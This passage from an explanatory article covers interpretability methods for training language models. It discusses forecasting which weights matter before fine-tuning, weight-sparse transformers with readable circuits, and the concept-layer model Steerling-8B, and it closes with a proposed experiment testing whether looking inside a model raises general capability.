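Researchers can also use a model's internals to decide which weights to train. Changing only the weights that matter for a task is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. But a model that can't yet do a task has no mechanism for it, so searching the model before training can pick out the wrong weights. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to estimate which weights will matter after training.

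They first fine-tune the model very slightly, on 1% of the data and at a hundredth of the normal step size. They look at how the importance of each weight starts to change, where importance means its effect on the answer, and then extrapolate:

future importance ≈ present importance + average rate of change × distance

Suppose a weight has an importance of 0.10, which grows by 0.02 per step at the start of a ten-step period and by an estimated 0.06 per step at the end. Averaging the two rates gives 0.04 per step, so its forecast importance is 0.10 + 0.04 × 10, or 0.50. A weight whose importance stays at 0.30 would rank above it today but below it in the forecast.

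The researchers then trained only the top-ranked 20% of the weights in Mistral 7B, an open model, and compared the result with other choices. The arithmetic problems used numbers of two to five digits.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on logic | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| A random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| 20% chosen by examining the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
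| 20% chosen by examining the model after the slight fine-tuning | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| 20% chosen by forecast | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The forecast did far better than choosing weights at random, which is the right control. Choosing them by examining the original model did no better than chance on logic, which supports the claim that the search has to look ahead. But the ordinary training run was probably flawed, since it did far worse than training a random fifth of the weights. All the runs used the same step size and three passes through the data, which may not have suited ordinary training. With LoRA, ordinary training reached 71.8% on arithmetic and the forecast reached 100%, but simply examining the model after the slight fine-tuning reached 99.6%.

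The forecast's advantage over that shortcut grew on harder arithmetic, with longer numbers and more steps. Differences on language tasks were small throughout. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with very short answers, often a single token, and say that their method doesn't yet extend to the long answers that most fine-tuning aims for. They tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on, so they showed that it learned the task more efficiently, but not that the ability carried over to other tasks.

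### Models built to be readable

Developers can train a model whose structure people can follow from the start, instead of interpreting an ordinary one. OpenAI did this with the models that close quotation marks using a small circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced all but about one in 1,000 weights to zero in their sparsest models. On simple Python tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

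In one small case, their readability let the researchers predict how a model would fail on unfamiliar input. The model has to close a list in Python with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. It decides by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. That average shrinks as the text gets longer: one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, but among 100 tokens it gives only 0.01. The researchers predicted that a long enough list would make the model choose wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read.

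These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. The researchers suggest using them to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in other models.

Guide Labs, a start-up, says that making a model readable can require much less sacrifice. Its Steerling-8B has about 8 billion weights, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available model designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, then placed a layer of concepts between an ordinary transformer and the final step that scores each possible token. Each token's score is exactly the sum of the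 concepts' contributions plus a remainder. For example, if "Texas" adds 1.5 to the score for "Austin", "state capitals" adds 1.2 and the remainder is 0.3, the total is 3.0. Switching off "state capitals" lowers it to 1.8.

The concept layer takes up 4% of the weights. Madsen and colleagues trained families of models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation, and report a small reduction in performance that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison between families is better evidence of the layer's effect on performance, because the open models differ from Steerling-8B in much more than readability.

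If these results hold for much larger models, developers would no longer have to choose between a capable model and a partly readable one. The model would be only partly readable because the layer shows which concepts raised a token's score, but the transformer underneath, which computes how active each concept is, remains as opaque as any other.

Evidence on how well people can steer Steerling-8B is mixed. *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay by the company's co-founder (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026), reports that suppressing the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29% and beat fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. Basu and colleagues tested the same model on patient cases and found no benefit. On the cases written by doctors, changing concepts associated with hazards corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Suppressing random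 concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong. Suppressing an unpleasant subject is probably much easier than improving a medical judgement, which depends on many concepts working together.

### Corrected faults or general ability

Most of these methods changed a particular behaviour and left general ability roughly unchanged. The model that Prasad and colleagues trained to invent fewer facts scored 67.2% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 69.2%, and 27.3% on graduate-level science questions, up from 26.3%. Bhalla and colleagues kept much of the accuracy that preference training had added, but they didn't add to it. When they used reward shaping to make a model more playful, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the correction.

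This fits McGrath's admission that Goodfire's techniques can so far shape only simple behaviours. To adjust a trait, a developer needs only to find its direction in the activations and decide whether to strengthen or weaken it. To strengthen a general ability the same way, the developer would need to know which of the model's computations carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and nobody has identified those computations.

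Using features as rewards could help indirectly. If probes could score legal arguments or experimental plans as efficiently as they score facts, developers could use reinforcement learning on many more kinds of work. This is the most promising link between interpretability and general capability in the research so far. However, nobody has shown that it works, and the probes would still need reliable labels to learn from.

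Researchers could settle the matter with a stricter version of the earlier test, in which two teams fine-tune the same model and only one can look inside. Olmo would be a good choice, since its data and training steps are public. Both teams would train on mathematics and code. One could use probes, features and weight forecasts, while the other would have an AI agent read, filter and rewrite the data. Both would have to use the same amount of computing, including what the first team's tools use. A third group should follow the first team's procedure with randomly chosen features and weights, because training a random fifth of the weights produced large gains in the arithmetic experiment.

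People outside the teams would choose the final tasks and keep them secret until training had finished. The tasks would come from fields missing from the training data, such as drafting contracts or planning a laboratory experiment. Each team would also need to repeat its training many times. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A gain of less than about 2.5 points could then easily be luck. With 20 runs each, researchers could detect a gain of about 1.3 points.

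The researchers should then give the team that can't look inside its model two, four and eight times as much computation. If that team catches up with twice as much, looking inside helps as much as doubling the computation. If the team that can look inside still leads when the other has eight times as much, and its model solves problems in the secret fields that the other model can't solve in hundreds of attempts, that would be strong evidence that understanding a model can raise a general capability.
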